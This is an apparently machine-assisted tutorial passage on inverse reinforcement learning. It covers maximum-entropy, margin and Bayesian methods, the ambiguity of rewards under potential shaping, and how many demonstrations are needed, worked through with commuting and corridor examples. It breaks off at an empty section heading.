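# Inferring reward functions from human demonstrations: why it takes so much data, and how subgoals and other structured input help

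## What inferring a reward from demonstrations involves

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from examples of their behavior. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step, with higher numbers for those that are better by the person's own standards. Engineers use IRL for tasks, such as driving, that many people do well but that are hard to write down as a formula. Economists use closely related methods to study the preferences behind people's choices.

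When a commuter drives across town to work, the *state* is whatever matters about the situation at one moment, here the stretch of road the car is on. The *actions* are the turns available at the next junction. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after the driver takes an action. A left turn nearly always leads into the street on the left, though ice or a stalled lorry can prevent it. States, actions and dynamics make up the *environment*. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

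A reward function for the commute might subtract a point for every minute of driving and a little more for every hard left turn. The driver cares about the sum over the whole trip. In tasks without a natural end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Its value is the average discounted sum of rewards from following it.

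Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from an environment and a reward and searches for a policy of high value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an environment and a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of a person's states and actions, and searches for a reward that explains them. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route to work equally good, so it fits any driver's trips, but many rewards that are more plausible also fit the same trips. Every IRL method has to handle this ambiguity.

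Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for picking one of them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to learn how to perform a task, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the probabilistic form that much later work builds on. Economists had already developed their own version. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the 1980s and show that, under common assumptions, its mathematics is nearly the same as that of inverse reinforcement learning.

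### Why learn a reward instead of copying the behaviour

*Behavioural cloning* is a simpler way to learn from a demonstrator. It trains a model to predict the person's action from each recorded state, much as one trains a model to label photographs. It doesn't need a reward, planning or knowledge of the dynamics.

A cloned policy can fail when the situation changes. Suppose the commuter always turns left at the church, and one day the council closes that street. The cloned policy has learned only the turn, so it can't supply another route. A program with the commuter's trade-offs between time, traffic and awkward turns can plan one on the new map. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point about highway driving, where retracing an expert's path would fail because the traffic is different each time. They write that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and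 transferable definition of the task".

In the commuting case, a reward is more succinct than a policy. A policy for a large city needs an entry for every stretch of road and every destination, while a reward may need only a couple of dozen weights that apply everywhere. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) that provides evidence for transfer. They trained a simulated four-legged robot by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The first method trained a policy to produce behaviour that a classifier could not distinguish from the expert's, and that policy failed completely on the disabled robot. The second method recovered a reward, from which the robot could learn a new, crawling gait. The robot needed no new demonstrations, but it still had to practise in its altered body. The theoretical guarantee for the second method also holds only for deterministic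 dynamics and for rewards that depend on the state alone.

Writing a reward by hand can be difficult even for someone who can do the task. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. The considerations are easier to list than to weight. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example that somebody would have to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Demonstrations provide a way to infer those weights without asking anyone to state them.

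### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Most of the early methods start from a list of *features*, measured properties of a state such as its speed limit or its distance from a pedestrian, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s and θᵢ is its unknown weight. Under this assumption, the value of a policy π is θ·μ(π), where μ(π) is the average total of each feature that π accumulates, discounted where there is discounting. Two policies with the same feature averages therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng show that if the learner's averages lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then the learner's value lies within ε of the expert's. So a program can aim to match the expert's averages without knowing the weights.

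Many different policies can produce the same averages, however. Ziebart and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy. Out of all the probability distributions over routes that match the demonstrator's feature averages, they take the most spread-out one, which shows no preference for any route beyond what the averages require. That distribution has a simple form:

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

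where f is the route's feature totals and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. The demonstrator, on this model, prefers better routes but sometimes takes worse ones.

Finding the weights is then a loop.

1. Guess the weights θ, for instance all zero.
2. Solve for the policy: work out how probable each action is in each state under the current weights.
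3. Compute the average feature totals that this policy accumulates.
4. Compare them with the demonstrator's averages and adjust: θ ← θ + α(expert features − learner features), where α is a step size. Return to step 2, and stop when the difference is negligible.

To see how the loop works, suppose there are five routes to the office that differ only in that one uses the ring road. The single feature is 1 on the ring road and 0 elsewhere, so each route totals 1 or 0. The commuter takes the ring road on eight mornings out of ten, so the expert average is 0.8. With θ = 0, all five routes have the same reward, the learner takes each with probability one fifth, and the learner average is 0.2. With α = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The learner solves again at θ = 0.3 and takes the ring road with probability e^0.3 / (e^0.3 + 4), about 0.25. This narrows the gap slightly, and the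 next update brings the weight to about 0.57. The loop settles where e^θ / (e^θ + 4) = 0.8, at θ = ln 16, or roughly 2.77.

The difference between the expert's and the learner's features is exactly the gradient of the log-probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations, so each update moves the weights in the direction that makes the recorded trips more probable. With deterministic dynamics this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. However, a finite best weight does not always exist. If the commuter had taken the ring road every morning, no finite θ would give that choice probability 1, and the updates would keep increasing the weight forever unless the programmer added a penalty on large weights.

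Five routes can be listed by hand, but in a real city the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the road network. The backward pass starts from the places where a trip can end and computes, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from there. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts from the origin, propagates the probability through the network turn by turn, and adds up the expected number of visits to each stretch of road. Multiplying these visits by the features gives the learner's averages.

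They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles in a network of over 300,000 road segments. The features were 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and kinds of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, and tested on the other 7,403. The model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. The gain is modest because travel time already explains most of a taxi driver's choice of route.

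So few trips were probably enough for so large a network because the researchers had supplied structure beforehand. They had chosen the 22 features by hand. They had also assumed that all drivers shared one set of weights, whatever their destination, so a trip to the airport was informative about a trip to the hospital.

The 2008 version handles chance in the dynamics only approximately. Its entropy counts randomness in the world as well as in the person's actions, and Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the model towards risky choices. A 2010 revision by Ziebart and colleagues, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

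### Maximum-margin and Bayesian methods

Maximum-margin IRL searches for a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms every alternative policy by as much as possible. Abbeel and Ng's version keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights that best separate the expert's feature averages from those of every policy on the list, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights leave a gap larger than ε. Some policy on the list then does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, although the algorithm may never have found that reward. The approach works poorly with imperfect demonstrations. If the commuter sometimes dawdles, there may be no reward that makes the recorded trips both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

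Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It starts from a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and draws samples from the resulting distribution. More probable rewards appear more often among the samples, which therefore show how much uncertainty remains. The original version assigns probabilities to the actions at each junction rather than to whole routes, and Ziebart and colleagues object that this can make equally good routes unequally probable. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first street. The Bayesian model gives the third route a probability of 50% and the two that share a street 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each route a third.

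The approaches are closely related. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. Rawat and Rust accordingly treat the algorithms as different principles for choosing one reward among many that fit. These principles are not evidence about the person, so when two methods produce different weights from the same trips, the trips may not be enough to determine which is right.

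### Demonstrations, samples and computation

IRL draws on three separate resources, and a method can save one while spending more of another.

Human demonstrations take a person's time and skill, though sometimes they can be collected from what people already do. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips that travellers had made for their own purposes. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. To teach a robot arm to load a dishwasher, a person may have to guide the arm through each demonstration, so collecting 110 million of them is impractical.

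*Samples of the environment* are recorded transitions: a state, an action and the state that followed. Collecting them requires a robot or a simulator, but not necessarily a human expert. A planner with a complete road map needs none. Where the dynamics are unknown, the program has to try actions, possibly a great many, and observe the results. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from such trials, is guaranteed to succeed only if the program keeps revisiting every combination of state and action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that methods that adjust the policy directly can also be wasteful, because in their basic form they learn only from experience generated by the current policy. IRL multiplies the number of samples needed, since step 2 of the loop is repeated after every change to the weights.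 With an accurate simulator, collecting most of them takes only computing time.

Most of the *computation* goes into that same step. In a general environment with |S| states and |A| actions, one sweep of the simplest planning method takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, and reaching a solution takes many sweeps. The number of states also grows quickly, and a robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint already has a million. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, reduces the computation by improving the policy only slightly between reward updates instead of solving for it in full.

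Abbeel and Ng also treat computation and data separately in their theory. One theorem limits the number of rounds of the loop, and another gives a number of expert trajectories that is enough for the learner to perform nearly as well as the expert. More computation can't make up for too little data, or more data for too little computation. Running the loop a million times on the commuter's ten trips would still leave the learner with only ten mornings' worth of information about how much the commuter likes the ring road.

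## Finding which rewards the demonstrations cannot tell apart

Ten mornings of driving leave much uncertain about what the commuter wants. Another thousand would remove some of that uncertainty but not all of it, because some rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour and so fit every further trip equally well. This is called *partial identifiability*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that its importance depends on the purpose. A program that imitates the driver can use any reward that produces the right driving, even if the driver's real preferences are different, but a program for understanding those preferences can't.

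### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the learner knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, that this policy is optimal, and that the reward depends only on the state. The reward is then a list R with one number per state. The policy is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

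(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The formula has three parts:

- P_a is a table with one row and one column per state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.
- P_π is the corresponding table for the policy. Its row for each state is the row of whichever action the policy takes there.
- (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. I is the identity matrix, and the inverse equals the endless sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so multiplying it by R adds the reward now, the average reward one step later times γ, and so on.

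Multiplying the state values by P_a gives the average value of the states that action a leads to. Amin and Singh (2016) observe in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is the action's *Q-value*, the long-run reward from taking a once and following π afterwards. The condition therefore requires that the person could not do better in any state by departing from the policy for one step. Checking single steps is enough, because a longer series of departures can improve on the policy only if some single departure does.

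As a small example, imagine a person in a flat with a kitchen and a study, who at each step can stay put or change rooms. The person always goes to the study and stays there, and γ is 0.9. The study's value is R(study) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10 R(study). The kitchen's value is R(kitchen) + 9 R(study). In either room, the policy leads to the study and the alternative leads to the kitchen, so both inequalities come out as

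10 R(study) − R(kitchen) − 9 R(study) = R(study) − R(kitchen) ≥ 0

So even with a complete record of the person's policy, we can conclude only that the study is at least as good as the kitchen. Their rewards could be 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or −3 and −50.

They could also both be 0. If R is zero everywhere, every state's value is zero, so the left side of the condition is zero for any policy and environment, and the inequality holds.

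Each inequality is linear in R, so the rewards that fit a policy form a convex region, meaning that any weighted average of two rewards that fit also fits. Real demonstrations usually leave a larger region than the formula suggests. Amin and Singh point out that recorded trips determine the policy only in the states they pass through. A reward then fits if at least one policy that agrees with the trips is optimal under it, whatever that policy does in other states.

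Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions *degeneracy* and proposed a heuristic for choosing among them. For each state, it takes the gap in Q-value between the policy's action and the next best one. It then chooses the reward that maximises the sum of these gaps minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. In the flat, this quantity is 2(R(study) − R(kitchen)) − λ(|R(study)| + |R(kitchen)|). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, any λ below 2 gives the study 1 and the kitchen −1, while any λ above 2 gives both rooms 0. The person's behaviour is the same in either case, so the answer depends on the programmer's choice of λ.

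### Representational and experimental ambiguity

Amin and Singh separate harmless ambiguity from the kind that can mislead a learner. The harmless kind, *representational* ambiguity, arises because different numbers can express the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units, as from dollars to cents. Adding a constant c to every state's reward raises the agent's total discounted reward by c/(1 − γ) no matter what it does. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment on the same states exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. They therefore convert each reward function to a standard form in which the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

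Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best plan if the task never ends. But if the commute ends at the office and each minute on the road earns an extra 5 points, the best plan may be to keep driving and never arrive.

Amin and Singh also count the zero reward, and every other constant reward, as representational ambiguity. No set of experiments can exclude a constant reward, since it satisfies the condition in every environment. Requiring an algorithm to recognise agents whose reward really is zero would not help, because such an agent may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that does have preferences. An algorithm that correctly reported "zero" for the first agent would then have to report it for the second too. Amin and Singh's definition of success therefore lets the algorithm return anything when the true reward is constant.

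*Experimental* ambiguity remains when rewards that differ even in standard form fit the same behaviour. The flat has none, because every non-constant reward in the region converts to 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the study. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Similarly, if the commuter's fastest route passes a bakery, we can't tell from the route whether the commuter also values passing it.

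Amin and Singh used a simulation to measure how much this can matter. Their mazes had 10 × 10 squares, of which one was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave the learner the agent's entire policy in a single maze, so it had no shortage of data about what the agent would do there. They then applied Ng and Russell's heuristic, trying 100 random mazes and ten values of λ. Even the best combination of maze and λ left an error above 5 on the worst-estimated square, more than half the value of the best square in the maze.

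### Potential shaping

Rewards that depend on the whole step, from one state to the next, allow a further kind of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found it while studying a practice in ordinary reinforcement learning, where programmers add extra rewards to guide an agent during training. Such bonuses can backfire. An agent that earns a point for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by pacing to and fro. Ng and colleagues showed how to add bonuses safely. The programmer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

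R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with Φ = 0 in states that end the task. This is *potential shaping*. A step into a state with high potential earns a bonus, and the next step has to pay it back. Over the first two steps of a trip the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, and so does that of every later state on a longer trip. By the end of the task, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This changes the total reward of every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so the best route does not change. Adding a constant c to the reward in a never-ending task is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

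Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number may make some other policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. Because potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a programmer can use it safely, but an observer of the finished behaviour can't detect whether a potential is present, which is an obstacle for IRL.

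A two-step corridor illustrates the effect. From the start s₀, a person can go to s₁ or a dead end. From s₁, they can go to the goal or another dead end. The task ends at the goal or at either dead end, and γ is 0.9. The reward R is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Shaping R with a potential of Φ(s₁) = 0.5, and zero in every other state, gives a second reward R′.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
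| s₀ → s₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| s₀ → dead end | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ → goal | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| s₁ → dead end | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

R describes a person who cares only about the goal, while R′ describes one who gets almost as much from reaching s₁ as from reaching the goal, perhaps because of a good view, and dislikes leaving s₁ for a dead end. But walking to the goal is worth 0.9 under both rewards (0.9 × 1 under R and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 under R′), and going to s₁ and then into the dead end is worth 0 under both. At s₁, going to the goal is worth exactly 1 more than going into the dead end under either reward.

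### What a demonstrator's mistakes add

An optimal person always walks to the goal, which shows that the goal beats the dead end but not by how much. A person who sometimes chooses badly provides more information, if how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. Under the usual model of noisy rationality, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β is the temperature. The difference between two actions' Q-values is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With β = 1, the person at s₁ chooses the goal with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%. If the goal were worth 2 instead of 1, the probability would be about 88%. So if β is known, a learner can recover the scale of the reward from how often the person chooses each action.

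The demonstrations don't reveal the potential. Under R′ the probability at s₁ is e^0.5/(e^0.5 + e^−0.5), which is again 73%. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping never changes the action probabilities in the maximum-entropy model. In that model the value of a state is V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), summing over the available actions, and Q(s, a) is the average of the reward plus γV(s′). Suppose that shaping lowers every Q-value in each state s by Φ(s). Then V(s) also falls by Φ(s). In the equation for Q(s, a), the shaped reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the lower value of the next state subtracts γΦ(s′), so the net change is −Φ(s), as supposed. Since the equation has only one solution, the supposition is correct. The factor exp(−Φ(s)/β) therefore appears in both the numerator and denominator of each action's probability and cancels.

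Conversely, if rewards depend on the state and action, any two that produce the same noisy policy must differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for their field's version of the model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this is because the policy depends on the Q-values only through differences between actions in the same state. The corridor has four unknown rewards, but the demonstrations supply only two independent probabilities, one at s₀ and one at s₁. They cannot determine the other two numbers, which are the potentials of those states.

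Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to rewards that may also depend on where a step ends up. They proved that if the demonstrator is noisily rational, the only undetectable changes to the reward are potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*, alone or in combination. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a left turn succeeds nine times in ten and ends in a stall on the ice the tenth time. A reward of 0 for both outcomes averages 0, and so does 1 for success and −9 for a stall, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The driver chooses the turn equally often in either case. Redistribution also covers any change to the reward of an impossible step, because a step with probability zero doesn't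 affect the average.

With an optimal demonstrator, many more changes to the reward are undetectable. Skalse and colleagues describe them through a function Ψ that assigns a new value to each state. Ψ can take any values, except that it must be 0 where the task ends. The reward for each optimal action must make the average of R′ + γΨ(s′) equal to Ψ(s), and the reward for every other action must make it smaller, by any amount. In the corridor, if Ψ(s₀) = 7 and Ψ(s₁) = −2, the reward for the step to s₁ must be 7 − 0.9 × (−2) = 8.8, and the reward for the step from there to the goal must be −2. If the reward for the dead end at s₁ is −3 and the reward for the one at s₀ is 0, an optimal person still walks to the goal, even though the reward for reaching it is negative.

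| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Noisily rational demonstrator, β known |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | undetectable | undetectable |
| Redistribution among the outcomes of an action | undetectable | undetectable |
| Any change to the reward of an impossible step | undetectable | undetectable |
| Multiplication by a positive number other than 1 | undetectable | detectable, unless all actions are equally good |
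| Making a bad action worse | undetectable | detectable |

For their results on the optimal demonstrator, Skalse and colleagues assume that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time, which Ng and Russell did not assume. An action that never occurs must then be worse than those that do. This rules out the zero reward, which makes every action optimal, if there is any action the person never takes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding, but they expect little harm to planning if it is wrong, because the learned reward will still not make a bad action optimal.

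Both columns of the table describe a learner that knows the whole policy. A learner that sees only trips learns nothing directly about places the person never visits. A noisy demonstrator eventually tries every action, so it misses only states that are unreachable from the starting point. An optimal demonstrator also misses every reachable place that the best routes avoid. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for noisy demonstrators to continuous states and actions, such as the angles of a robot's joints. There too, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward on steps that the demonstrator takes with probability zero.

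### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for deciding whether a particular ambiguity is harmful. They treat the source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity, such as the probabilities of all trips. The intended use is another function g, which takes a reward and returns what the user wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

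f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A data source fails the test if even one pair of rewards produces the same data but gives different results in use. No algorithm can fix this, because it would receive the same data under either reward and so could not tell which one was correct.

Planning in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations passes the test. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator or either of the two standard kinds of noisy demonstrator contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. In the original corridor, a learner will walk to the goal whether it uses R or R′.

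Suppose someone then adds a door from s₀ straight to the goal. No demonstration uses the door, so the learner has to supply a reward for that step, and the obvious choice is the reward it has learned for arriving at the goal. Walking through s₁ is worth 0.9 under both R and R′, but the door is worth 1 under R and 0.5 under R′, so the learner takes the door if it has learned R and ignores it if it has learned R′. When R is the person's true reward, ignoring the door loses 0.1. In a corridor of ten steps, where walking is worth only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, ignoring a door at the start would lose about 0.61.

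The shaping formula gives the right reward for the door, 1 + 0.9 × 0 − Φ(s₀) = 1, since potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment if one applies it to every step. But the learner has no information that its reward contains a potential, and the old data don't constrain the door's reward because that step was impossible in the old corridor. The learner assumes that arriving at the goal always gives the same reward, which holds for R but not for R′. More generally, the learned reward for the last step is 1 − Φ(s₁), and the learner passes up the door whenever this is below 0.9, which means whenever Φ(s₁) is above 0.1.

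More trips through the old corridor can't correct this, because every trip is equally probable under R and R′. In Bayesian IRL, each new demonstration therefore multiplies the probabilities of both rewards by the same number, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior, even after a million trips.

A change in the dynamics can be as damaging as a new door. If the ice gets worse and the left turn ends in a stall two times in ten, a reward of 0 for both outcomes still averages 0, but the reward of 1 for success and −9 for a stall now averages 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. A reward of −5 for success and 45 for a stall also averaged 0 before, and now averages 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's outcome probabilities change, its new average could be any number, because for each number some reward fits the old data and produces that average. They conclude that none of the sources subject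 to redistribution, which include all the standard kinds of demonstration, can guarantee transfer to changed dynamics.

The proof works only if rewards can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, but potential shaping still is. The shaping term then contains the average of Φ over the next states under the old dynamics. When the dynamics change, this average changes and the term no longer cancels.

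The favourable result for planning in the old environment also assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator who behaves as the model specifies. Standard models assume that people discount future rewards by the same factor γ at every step. Skalse and Abate find in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025) that IRL may not identify even the correct optimal policy when people discount in some other way.

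### Assumptions that single out one reward

Economists commonly remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. Kang calls this the *anchor-action* assumption. Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines uses replacement as the anchor and treats the cost of a new engine as known instead of estimating it.

We can do the calculation for the corridor by hand. Suppose that dead ends give a reward of 0, that β = 1, and that the person at s₁ chooses the goal 73% of the time. The log-ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the goal's Q-value exceeds the dead end's by 1. The dead end ends the task and gives no reward, so its Q-value is 0 and the goal's is 1. Because the goal also ends the task, its reward must be 1. Now suppose that the person at s₀ goes to s₁ about 71% of the time, as the model predicts if the person evaluates the first step assuming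 that the second will be the best one. The log-ratio is 0.9, so the step to s₁ has a Q-value of 0.9. The discounted value of being at s₁ is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the reward for the step is 0, and the calculation has recovered R exactly.

It would have returned the same answer if R′ had been the true reward. In that case the person enjoys s₁, walking is worth 0.9 and the door is worth 0.5. A learner relying on the anchor would conclude that the door is worth 1, use it, and lose 0.4. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right in the old corridor, where R and R′ explain behaviour equally well. Once there is a door, the anchor affects what the learner does, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the person.

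Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends on the state alone. This assumption rules out many potentials, because shaping usually makes the reward differ between actions in the same state, as it does at s₁. According to Kang, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant only if, under the environment's dynamics, every non-constant potential would introduce such a difference. An environment fails this condition if, for example, its states are the days of the week and every action leads to the next day. How much a person likes Mondays then has no effect on their choices, because no action can change when Monday comes.

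Adversarial IRL, the method that recovered a usable reward for the four-legged robot, assumes that the reward depends only on the state. It trains a classifier to separate the expert's steps from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a potential term in the hope that training will divide the two correctly. Kang shows that, with deterministic dynamics, even perfect training determines only the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities, which one could estimate directly from the demonstrations. Separating the reward from the potential requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, demonstrations that cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

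Different evidence can replace some of these assumptions. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if the demonstrator is noisily rational, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

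## Estimating how many demonstrations are needed

More demonstrations can't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they do reduce the rest of the uncertainty, at a rate that statistical theory predicts. The commuter took the ring road on eight mornings out of ten, which gave a weight of 2.77. Seven mornings would have given 2.23 and nine would have given 3.58, and a commuter with the same preferences could easily produce any of these by chance. The typical size of this chance variation is the *standard error* of the estimate, which is about 0.79 here. It shrinks with the square root of the number of mornings, so halving it would take forty mornings instead of ten.

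### A single yes-or-no choice

Suppose a driver chooses each morning between two routes that are alike except that one follows the coast. The only unknown is θ, the weight the driver puts on the coast. With a temperature of β = 1, the driver takes the coast road with probability p = e^θ/(e^θ + 1). After n mornings, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). To bring it down to 0.1, the learner needs

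n = 1/(p(1 − p) × 0.01)

| How often the driver takes the coast road | Weight θ | Mornings needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 625 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.60 | about 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | about 100,100 |

The consistent driver needs more observation because their behaviour hardly depends on the exact weight. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 raises the share of coastal mornings from 50% to 52.5%. Raising θ from 4.60 to 4.70 raises the share from 99% to about 99.1%, a change that takes thousands of mornings to detect.

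Learning the direction of a strong preference takes far fewer demonstrations than learning its strength. A driver who takes the coast road 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of taking it ten times in a row, while a driver who doesn't prefer it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance. Ten mornings are therefore usually enough to show that the driver prefers the coast road, but even a hundred mornings in a row on that road would be compatible with any weight above about 3.5.

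When a preference is weak, its direction is the part that takes many demonstrations to learn. If the driver takes the coast road 55% of the time, about 400 mornings are needed for the observed share to be two standard errors away from half. But a mistake about this driver does little harm, because the coast is worth only 0.2 to them.

Whether the strength matters depends on how the learner will use it. If the two routes always stay alike, the direction is enough to choose the right one. If roadworks add ten minutes to the coast road, the program needs an estimate of how much delay the driver would accept. But it may not need a standard error of 0.1. For the driver at 99%, estimating the weight to within a tenth of its size takes only about 480 mornings.

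### Curvature

The quantity p(1 − p) is an example of *curvature*, which measures how sensitive behaviour is to a change in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the calculation to many features and many steps in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study the method behind maximum causal entropy IRL, which picks the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = J(θ) − θ · f

Here f is the demonstrator's average total of each feature. J(θ) is the highest value any policy can reach under the weights θ, counting both reward and a bonus of β times the policy's randomness. The slope of L is the learner's feature averages minus the demonstrator's, the same difference that maximum entropy IRL uses to update the weights. The curvature of L is how fast the learner's feature averages change as the weights change. With d weights, it is a table C with d rows and d columns.

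If the dynamics are deterministic, C is the covariance of the feature totals across the trips that the learner's policy would take, divided by β. When a feature's total varies widely from trip to trip, its curvature is high, and a few trips are enough to estimate its weight well. The curvature is zero if the total never varies. For example, if the commuter's home and office are on opposite sides of a river with a single bridge, every trip crosses the bridge once, so the learner can't infer how much the commuter likes crossing it, however many trips it observes.

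Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in their setting, two weight vectors produce the same distribution of trips exactly when the curvature is zero in the direction from one to the other. They also show that the directions of zero curvature are the same for every weight vector. Replacing the commuter with someone who has different tastes would therefore not help, because that person has to use the bridge too.

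Low curvature also arises when two features nearly always occur together. If most of the city's fast roads charge a toll, the learner can infer from the commuter's trips how much the commuter likes fast toll roads, but little about speed and tolls separately. If the two features have a correlation of 0.95 across trips, the learner needs about ten times as many trips to estimate each weight as it would if they were uncorrelated.

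The temperature β affects the curvature both directly and through p. In the coastal example, the standard error is β/√(n p(1 − p)) if the learner knows β. If the coast is worth 1 to the driver, then at β = 10 the choices are almost random, and reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,000 mornings. At β = 0.1 the driver almost never takes the other road, and it takes about 22,000. The temperature that requires the fewest mornings is about 0.42, where the driver takes the better road 92% of the time and 230 mornings are enough.

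### The rate for many features

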